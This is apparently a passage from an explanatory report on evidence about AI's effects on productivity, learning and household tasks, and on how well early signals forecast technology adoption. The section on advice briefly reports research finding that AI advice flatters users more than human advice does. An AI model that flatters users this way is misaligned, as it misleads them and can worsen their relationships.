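after adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. A negative *S* means that AI saved time. The estimate was +19%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. When the study was over, they thought it had cut it by 20%, or from 100 minutes to 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast cuts of 39% and 38%.

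The developers reported their own times for each task. Those times showed a slowdown, although the developers believed overall that AI had sped them up. Working with AI may feel easier, and people can mistake less effort for less time.

Sixteen people are a small sample, and the plausible range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The setting was also hard for AI because the developers knew their code extremely well, their projects had strict quality standards, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They say the result doesn't mean that AI is useless in other settings or that later models wouldn't help in this one.

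A trial at Google had found the opposite. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) studied 96 of the company's engineers in the summer of 2024, all working on the same complex task, and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster. That estimate was also very uncertain. AI may help more with a set task than with a problem in code the programmer has maintained for years. Neither trial should be quoted alone as the effect of AI on programming.

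### What newer models changed

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. The uncertainty ranges ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

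METR considers these numbers unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. Across all ten, AI saves 23%, but if the developer holds back the four, the measured saving is only 5%. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

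METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but its data are only weak evidence of how much larger. The developers' reluctance to work without AI isn't conclusive either, since people in the first trial also believed AI was helping them.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Asked how much AI increased the value of their work, respondents gave lower median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value when people use AI for minor tasks they would otherwise skip. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but might not have made the chart at all without it.

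Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated.

The survey also asked what people would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR puts little weight on this, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries and partly because some answers exceeded a full salary. It suggests that a future survey should actually take AI away from some respondents for a month, which would give people a reason to answer carefully.

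Some specialists now appear to gain far more than the developers in either trial. Anthropic said its staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this means researchers' output has at least doubled, provided that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long finished work would take a person unaided, and found a small but growing number of days on which one contributor to OpenAI's Codex project produced more than 24 hours' worth. These people build AI for a living, so their gains are a poor guide to what somebody planning a holiday gets from a chatbot.

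### Learning with AI

Students have been the subjects of some of the best recent experiments on everyday use, and the results point in both directions.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a short essay. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test taken afterwards without AI, those students scored 6.3 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The difference was 0.25 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average student ahead of another tenth of the class. A week later it was 0.27 standard deviations.

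Only 69% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. If only those students benefited, their average gain was about 0.36 standard deviations. They mostly asked for explanations, and only 16% had AI draft text. They spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking things up, and independent graders rated their essays higher. They enjoyed the work more but were also more likely to break the rules during the test.

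In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) reported experiments with 1,222 people, which found that those who had used AI did worse and gave up more often once they had to work without it. In the first experiment, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that had been given the answers, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone.

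This comparison was not quite fair because the researchers had dropped everyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed weak participants from the group without AI, but weak participants in the AI group could stay in by copying its answers. The researchers fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. Among the 585 people who remained, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The difference in skipping was smaller than before, with rates of 10% for those who had used AI and 7% for the others, and could easily be due to chance. The evidence that AI lowers later performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

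How people used the assistant seemed to affect their results. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But the participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The few who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89%, which suggests that more capable or determined people were less likely to ask for answers.

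The Middlebury students could win money for correct answers and had a test coming, so they had good reason to learn. Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of how well they did, and the assistant would give a solution to anyone who typed "answer?". Most people also get better at fractions by practicing, and AI took that practice away. The two studies are consistent if AI helps people who use it to understand something and harms those who use it to avoid the work. To test this directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive either explanations or answers.

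### Advice, wellbeing and household tasks

*Tailored to you* (2026) reviews experiments in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But people mostly ignored moral advice that came with poor reasons. AI advice also tends to flatter the person asking more than human advice does, and this flattery can change how people feel about their relationships. A user who hears that they were right in every quarrel may be very satisfied with the chatbot but get on worse with their family.

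An app designed for wellbeing had more encouraging results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial at several institutions, people given the Flourish app came to feel a stronger sense of belonging and greater closeness to their university, while the control group changed little. The analysis included everyone who received the app, even those who hardly opened it, so the benefit can't come from counting only the keenest users.

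Participants in the trial used the app 3.49 days a week on average, with a standard deviation of 3.46. That is about as large as a standard deviation can be on a scale from 0 to 7 days, so either nearly everybody used the app every day or not at all, or one of the numbers is wrong. The study also required people to use the app twice a week, which makes the average weak evidence of the app's appeal. Trials often pay or push people to keep using a product. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, participants earned weekly vouchers and got an evening reminder if they had been inactive.

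The most detailed evidence on household tasks comes from *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), which used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The researchers could not assign ChatGPT at random, and households that adopted it probably already differed from others. They therefore measured how much of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites used for tasks a chatbot could do. Households with more of this browsing were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later, and the researchers compared how their browsing changed with how it changed in households that had done less.

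Researchers estimate that ChatGPT did not change how much time people spent on productive tasks, such as job searches and homework, but multiplied leisure browsing by about four and a half. They infer that people got more done in the same productive time, and calculate that ChatGPT made these tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. Workplace experiments typically find gains of 25% to 56%.

These estimates need more caution than those from a randomised trial. An increase of one standard deviation in a household's 2021 score raised its chance of adopting ChatGPT by only 2.5 percentage points. If the whole effect came through ChatGPT, a rise in leisure browsing of about 4% per standard deviation would be enough to produce the very large estimate for adopters. Anything else that caused a 4% difference, such as a change in what these households watched online, could explain the entire result. The data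 also exclude phones and don't measure what people achieved. The efficiency gain comes from a model of how people divide their time, and more hours of leisure browsing are not necessarily a benefit, since people seem to regret much of their social media use.

### How quickly the results age

In both surveys and experiments, the benefits of generative AI vary a great deal from person to person. Some users would refuse $400 to go without AI for a month, while others would give it up for a dollar. Among people doing the same task, some rely on AI and others ignore it.

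Surveys and experiments disagree most about how much time AI saves, with surveys generally giving larger figures. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when AI could do much more. The difference between a 2026 survey and a 2024 experiment therefore reflects both exaggeration and real progress. As far as METR knows, only the trial by Becker and colleagues has compared perceived and measured time savings in the same people, who overestimated their gains by about 40 percentage points. Users of current models may be wrong by a different amount.

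Findings about speed probably go out of date fastest. The first METR trial used models from early 2025, and the point estimate for returning developers went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speed-up within about a year, although the ranges around the two estimates overlap slightly. The Middlebury students used GPT-4o, which was already old when the paper came out. Survey figures also go out of date quickly. The share of working-age Americans who had used AI outside work in the previous week rose from 29% in the third quarter of 2024 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026.

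The harm to learning may last longer, because it doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. The assistant in the fraction experiments already had every answer, so people who copied from a more capable model would still have missed the practice. A product that gave hints first might help, but people in a hurry might well prefer one that gave the answer right away.

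## Forecasts from early signals and how they turned out

Cohort studies and experiments take months, and the product may have changed by the time the results come out. Anyone who wants to know sooner whether a new product will last has to rely on search interest, early sales, who buys first, or expert opinion. These signals have mostly been poor predictors, but some of their errors are regular enough for forecasters to correct for them.

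### Search interest and the Facebook forecast

Search data are the easiest early signal to test because they are free and cover many services at once. In *Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services*, Bauckhage and Kersting (2014) fitted three standard curves, including the Bass curve of new adoptions, to more than 8,000 series of weekly Google searches. The series covered 175 web services in 45 countries and worldwide, from January 2004 to March 2013. Almost 90% of the series had a similar shape, with searches growing for four to six years and then starting to fall.

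This regularity is weaker than it sounds. Even the best of the three curves failed a standard test of fit for over a third of the worldwide series. All three curves also eventually fall to zero, so fitting them to a growing service will produce a forecast of decline. The data affect only when the decline comes and how steep it is. But searches for Amazon were still rising in most countries in 2013, well over a decade after the company started.

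The middle of the three curves predicted that searches for Facebook would halve by 2017. The Bass curve predicted a faster decline and the third curve a slower one, although all three were fitted to the same data.

A more dramatic forecast came out at about the same time. Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, treated joining a social network as catching a disease. In the usual model of an epidemic, patients recover at a fixed rate. Cannarella and Spechler, two graduate students at Princeton, thought that people leave a network because others are leaving, so they made leaving contagious as well:

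d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − ν*IR*/*N*

d*R*/d*t* = ν*IR*/*N*

Here *S* is the number of people who might join, *I* the number of users, *R* the number who have left or refuse to join, and *N* the total. The constants β and ν determine how fast joining and leaving spread. The model fitted the rise and fall of searches for MySpace with 75% less squared error than the ordinary disease model. But MySpace was a single case, and the new model had an extra number to adjust.

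Cannarella and Spechler acknowledge that every network in their model eventually empties if even one person is in *R* at the start, because *R* can only grow. The fall is also sudden. In their best fit for Facebook, ν is about 0.05 a week, so the number of people who have left doubles roughly every 14 weeks as long as most users remain. With that value of ν, a network goes from having lost a tenth of its users to four fifths in about 72 weeks.

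The evidence that Facebook had started down this path was a dip in searches during 2013. Before measuring the dip, Cannarella and Spechler reduced all the figures after early October 2012 by about a fifth to remove a sudden jump, which they blamed on a change at Google. They note that without the data from after 2012, the model would also have allowed Facebook to stay the same size indefinitely. The data hardly determined what share of people were in *R* at the start, since any value from one in a billion to four in ten thousand gave a squared error within 15% of the best fit.

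In the best fit, Facebook would shrink to 20% of its peak by around the end of 2014, while alternative fits put the date between July 2014 and February 2016. The paper's conclusion gives a looser and better-known forecast of an 80% loss between 2015 and 2017.

Facebook had almost 1.2 billion users when a Princeton study forecast that it would lose 80% of them, according to Planet Princeton's *Facebook Pokes Fun at Princeton, Debunks Study* (2014). That loss would have left about 240 million. Instead, Facebook (2018) reported 2.13 billion monthly users at the end of 2017, 14% more than a year earlier, and 1.40 billion daily users.

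The mistake was to treat searches for Facebook as a measure of visits. Many people used to reach the site by typing its name into Google, but they stopped once they had the app on their phone. By December 2016, 1.74 billion of Facebook's 1.86 billion monthly users were using it on a mobile device. Suppose 100 people visit a site every day, 40 of them through Google. If 180 people visit every day three years later, but only 20 search for it, searches have halved even though visits have risen by 80%.

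Bauckhage and Kersting cite research showing that more than 25% of searches come from people looking for a site they already know. They take this as a sign that searches reflect real interest. But it also explains why the signal failed, because people stop making these searches when they install an app.

Critics saw the problem within days. Slate (2014) pointed out that, by the same reasoning, people must have started losing interest in high-speed internet around 2005, when searches for "broadband" fell. It added that Facebook published its active user numbers, although Cannarella and Spechler had described such data as hard to get. Facebook's data scientists replied with a parody, which Language Log's *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)* reproduces. They used searches for Princeton to predict that the university would lose half its students by 2018 and have none left by 2021.

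Bauckhage and Kersting objected that the parody contained no data on how much people used Facebook. They also thought their own results seemed to support the Princeton forecast. But both teams had used the same Google data, so their agreement was not independent evidence. Bauckhage and Kersting had forecast only searches, so Facebook's user numbers can't show whether they were right.

A third forecast from early 2014 did better. Ribeiro, at Carnegie Mellon University, used records of the websites people visited to predict that interest in Facebook would stay level for years. The records came from volunteers who had installed a browser toolbar and were hardly typical users. Facebook kept growing, but the forecast's error was much smaller than that of the forecast based on a very large sample of searches.

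Searches for MySpace fell along with its use, so a decline in searches can warn that people are leaving a service. But searches can also decline because people have started reaching the service another way, so a forecaster needs to know how they get there. Website visits are ambiguous for the same reason. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell in 2023, soon after OpenAI released a phone app, and some of the missing visitors may have switched to the app.

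### The mood of early posts

The tone of attention can also change. In *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Truong (2025) collected tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, Bing AI or Microsoft Office Copilot and used software to score each from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). In the first 100 days after ChatGPT's release, the average score peaked at about 0.37 around day 30, fell to about 0.24 a month later, and was around 0.27 by the third month. Truong interprets this as a complete Gartner hype cycle, from peak to trough to plateau.

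Despite its title, the study doesn't measure adoption. The tone fell mostly in January 2023, when, according to Similarweb, ChatGPT's daily visitors more than doubled. Anyone forecasting that month's use from the mood on Twitter would have got the direction wrong.

The recovery is also tiny, 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, and Truong gives no margin of error. The products people were discussing changed as well. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, and announced Copilot for Office only after the 100 days had ended. New people joining the discussion could also have moved the average, even if nobody's opinion changed.

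Truong also had software label the tweets with 28 emotions and matched these to the Kübler-Ross curve, a model of grief that begins with shock and ends with acceptance. The match is loose, since approval, which belongs to the final stage, was falling, while disgust, which belongs to an early stage, was rising. Truong assigned the stages to existing data, so the study shows that one can describe early reactions to AI in these terms, but it doesn't test whether anyone could have predicted the next stage.

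### Early sales

Sales reflect use more closely than searches or tweets do, and forecasters often fit the Bass model to the first few years of sales. But early sales in a small market where people adopt a little more readily are almost the same as in a large one. They differ noticeably only when the smaller market starts to run out of new adopters.

In a market of 100 people where outside influence (*p*) is 0.03 and imitation (*q*) is 0.38, the model gives 7.4 new adoptions a year when 15 people have adopted. In a market of 80 people with *p* = 0.0375 and *q* = 0.3875, it gives 7.2 at the same point. Early sales data are rarely good enough to reveal a difference of 3%. When 60 people have adopted, the model gives 10.3 new adoptions a year for the larger market and 6.6 for the smaller one. The difference is obvious by then, but most of the growth is over.

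*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* found that errors in these forecasts tend to run in one direction. The estimated market size is often close to the number of people who have already adopted. In conditions typical of marketing, that estimate can be 20% too low, and the estimated strength of imitation 30% too high. The bias appeared even in simulations where adoption followed the Bass model, so it doesn't depend on having the wrong theory.

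The study also tracked how the estimates for twelve real innovations changed as later data came in. On average, when the number of adopters grew by 10%, the estimated market size grew by about 5%. A forecaster who refits the curve every year will therefore keep predicting that growth is nearly over, while repeatedly raising the estimate of the market's final size. More elaborate models didn't help, and for six innovations, adding parameters made the drift worse.

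Adding a quarter to every early estimate would not reliably correct the forecast. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions, depending on whether the adoption curve is skewed towards early or late adopters.

Even a perfect estimate of market size doesn't measure retention. Nearly everyone who tried Sora stopped using it within a month, so a better forecast of its downloads would have helped little.

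### Customers who pick failures

*Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015) found that whether more early sales are a good sign for a new product depends on who is buying. Nearly every forecasting model assumes they are a good sign whoever the buyers are. The study used more than ten million loyalty-card transactions by about 128,000 customers of a large American convenience-store chain between November 2003 and November 2005. Of the 8,809 new products these customers bought, 40% were still on sale three years later.

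Using products introduced before July 2004, the researchers calculated what share of the new products each customer bought later failed. They sorted customers who had bought at least two new products into four groups, from those who mostly picked successes to those who picked failures more than two thirds of the time. They then tested whether each group's purchases in the first 15 weeks predicted which of 2,935 products introduced over the following year would survive.

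A product was more likely to survive when the two groups with the better record bought it, and less likely when the other two did. Anderson and colleagues call customers in those other two groups harbingers of failure. For example, people who bought Diet Crystal Pepsi were more likely to have bought Frito Lay Lemonade, and both products failed. With total sales held at the average, raising the harbingers' share of sales from 25% to 50% cut the chance of survival by about 31%.

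In the fitted model, a product with no early sales has a 40% chance of surviving. If it sells 100 units, the chance falls to under 1% when half go to the customers with the worst record, and rises to 72% when half go to those with the best. These figures probably come from the edge of the data, because the sampled customers bought the average product only about 50 times in its first year.

The likely reason is that harbingers have unusual tastes. They also tend to buy established products that few other people want. Their enthusiasm for a product is a sign that it suits a small market, and the pattern doesn't depend on anyone copying or avoiding them. It held when the researchers used only the first five weeks of sales, when they measured success by market share, and when they took the two sets of products from different categories. It was weakest, though still present, for customers in another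 part of the country. Simester, Tucker and Yang found in *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure* that whole postal districts can be harbingers too.

Repeat purchases make the signal stronger, which is a problem for forecasts that rely on retention. When Anderson and colleagues defined harbingers as people who had bought flops at least three times each, doubling harbingers' share of a product's sales from 25% to 50% cut its chance of survival by 56%. Loyal early users may therefore show only that a few people like the product. For a new AI app, it would help to know whether the users who stay resemble the people who haven't tried it yet.

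Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on apps, although Apple and Google have the records to run one. Apps might give a different result, because the average item in the physical stores cost about $4, and a shop has to drop a slow seller to free the shelf, whereas an app with a small, loyal following can stay available for years. But the first users of new technology are often enthusiasts who put up with faults that other people wouldn't, so unrepresentative early buyers may be an even bigger problem for apps.

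### Expert forecasts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked how past forecasts had turned out. Of nine features that might explain accuracy, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts can, however, take account of things that sales figures leave out, such as a rival about to launch.

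The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, even if not on time. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so adding a few years to every prediction wouldn't improve them.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, followed this up by assessing forecasts made ten or more years ahead, on subjects from food to energy. A forecast counted as a success if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date, so a 1990 prediction for 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts that extended a trend again beat expert opinion. Beyond ten years, a longer horizon made no further difference to accuracy.

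In an example from Mullins, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 counts as fulfilled because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be common by then does not. The distinction matters for consumer products because experts who are good at predicting whether engineers can make something may be much worse at predicting whether people will want it. A single success rate for both kinds of forecast would hide that difference.

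Computing has been fairly predictable. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

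These success rates may be weak evidence of the forecasters' skill. Open Philanthropy paid for Mullins's study, and its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concludes that such records are hard to learn from. Old forecasts are often vague. For example, it is unclear whether a chess computer would fulfil a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and without a simple rival method for comparison, it is impossible to know whether they predicted difficult things or easy ones. Experts may have been right more often about whether an event would happen because they chose safer events.

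### Predictions about consumer AI from 2022 to 2025

Predictions about consumer AI have many of the same faults, but some included a date or a number, so readers can check them.

Dismissive forecasts did well on individual apps but badly on chatbots. One investor thought people might soon forget Lensa's avatars, which was about right. But the wider conclusion that AI pictures were a fad was wrong, as was the common view in the summer of 2023 that ChatGPT had peaked.

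Enthusiasts were more often right about general use than about particular products. Bill Gates wrote in December 2023 that significant use of AI by the general population of rich countries was probably 18 to 24 months away. In the second half of 2025, when that period ended, about half of working-age Americans were using generative AI outside work, which surely counts as significant even though the word is vague. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it reached that number more than half a year late.

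The start-up Humane made a $699 AI assistant that people pinned to their clothes. It hoped to sell 100,000 in 2024, but the New York Times reported that it had only about 10,000 orders by early April. The company shut the service down in February 2025. Sam Altman compared Sora's launch with ChatGPT's, but the comparison looked reasonable for only a few weeks.

In February 2024, Gartner forecast that traditional search engine volume would drop 25% by 2026 as people turned to chatbots. This is one of the most precise predictions, but it is also among the hardest to score. Google reported in 2025 that its searches were still growing, which suggests the forecast was wrong. However, Google now answers many searches with AI, and someone could argue that those are no longer traditional.

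Forecasts that AI would reach the general public held up, but predictions of when it would happen and which products would win were less reliable. This fits what Fye and colleagues found about experts. However, people remember these predictions because they were strikingly right or wrong, so counting them wouldn't give a fair success rate. Most also came from people with something to sell or a reputation for scepticism to maintain.

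### A worked forecast

A forecaster can start from a base rate, the share of similar past products that had a given outcome, and adjust it for a weak signal. If an AI app has lost most of its publicity and half its weekly users, a forecast of its chance of recovery has to define recovery, for example as passing its old peak in weekly users within three years.

The Economist's estimate that six in ten technologies never recover from a slump gives a starting chance of 40%. Now suppose the app's recent users are staying at an unusually high rate, and that such strong retention is four times as likely among products that recover as among products that don't. This ratio is invented, since nobody has measured it. The calculation is easiest with odds:

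(40 ÷ 60) × 4 = 2.67, and 2.67 ÷ (1 + 2.67) = 73%

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 products that slumped, 40 recovered and 60 didn't. If 80% of those that recovered and 20% of those that didn't had strong retention, that is 32 plus 12, or 44 products with strong retention. Of these 44, 32 recovered, which is 73%.

With weak retention, the chance of recovery would drop to 14%, since 8 such products recovered and 48 didn't. This figure depends on the share of each group that had strong retention, as well as the ratio between those shares. If only 40% of the products that recovered and 10% of those that didn't had strong retention, the ratio would still be four and strong retention would still give a 73% chance. Weak retention would give 31%, making it less of a warning, because more of the products that recovered would have had it.

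The evidence from convenience stores is a reason to doubt the ratio. If the loyal users have unusual tastes, strong retention might be only 1.5 times as likely among products that recover as among those that don't, and it would raise the chance of recovery from 40% to just 50%.

The choice of comparison class can matter just as much. The last column applies the invented ratio of four to several possible starting points. The rates for packaged goods come from other research that Anderson and colleagues cite.

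| Comparison class | Starting chance | Chance after strong retention |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that slumped | 40% | 73% |
| Breakthrough technologies in general, completing the hype cycle | 20% | 50% |
| New packaged goods, lowest rate cited | 10% | 31% |
| New packaged goods, highest rate cited | 47% | 78% |

The forecast ranges from 31% to 78%, although the evidence about the app is the same in every row. The 20% figure is a poor choice because it includes technologies that never slumped, and this app already has. Packaged goods are also a poor choice because staying on a shop's shelf is different from winning back lost users. Anderson and colleagues' survival rate for new products happens to be 40%, a coincidence that could easily be mistaken for confirmation. The first class fits best, but it mixes products that companies buy with products that people choose for themselves.

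A narrower class, such as AI apps that slumped, would be more relevant but contain very few cases. If two out of five such apps had recovered, the starting chance would again be 40%, but with only five cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A sensible forecaster would try both the broad and the narrow class, and distrust a conclusion that held for only one.

Comparisons with past products are even weaker when the tool keeps improving. A 3D television bought in 2010 worked the same way two years later, while a chatbot may get a much better model several times in two years. However, the historical rate already includes some products that recovered because the technology improved, as QR codes did after Apple built a scanner into the iPhone's camera, so only unusually fast improvement justifies raising the starting estimate.

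If upgrades rescued a quarter of the products that would otherwise fail, the starting chance would rise from 40% to 55%, and strong retention would then raise it to 83%. But rivals improve too. If their upgrades instead prevented a quarter of the expected recoveries, the starting chance would fall to 30% and the final one to 63%. A forecaster can't choose between these adjustments from the pace of progress alone. The choice depends on whether the app gains more from better models than its competitors do. A small app that does one job may lose its users once a general chatbot can do that job for free.

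Retention figures also go out of date as a tool improves. A 90-day figure describes people who joined at least 90 days ago, perhaps to use a model that the company has since replaced. Someone who left because the app kept making mistakes might stay with the new version. A forecaster would need new figures after each major release and have to allow for the curious newcomers it attracts.
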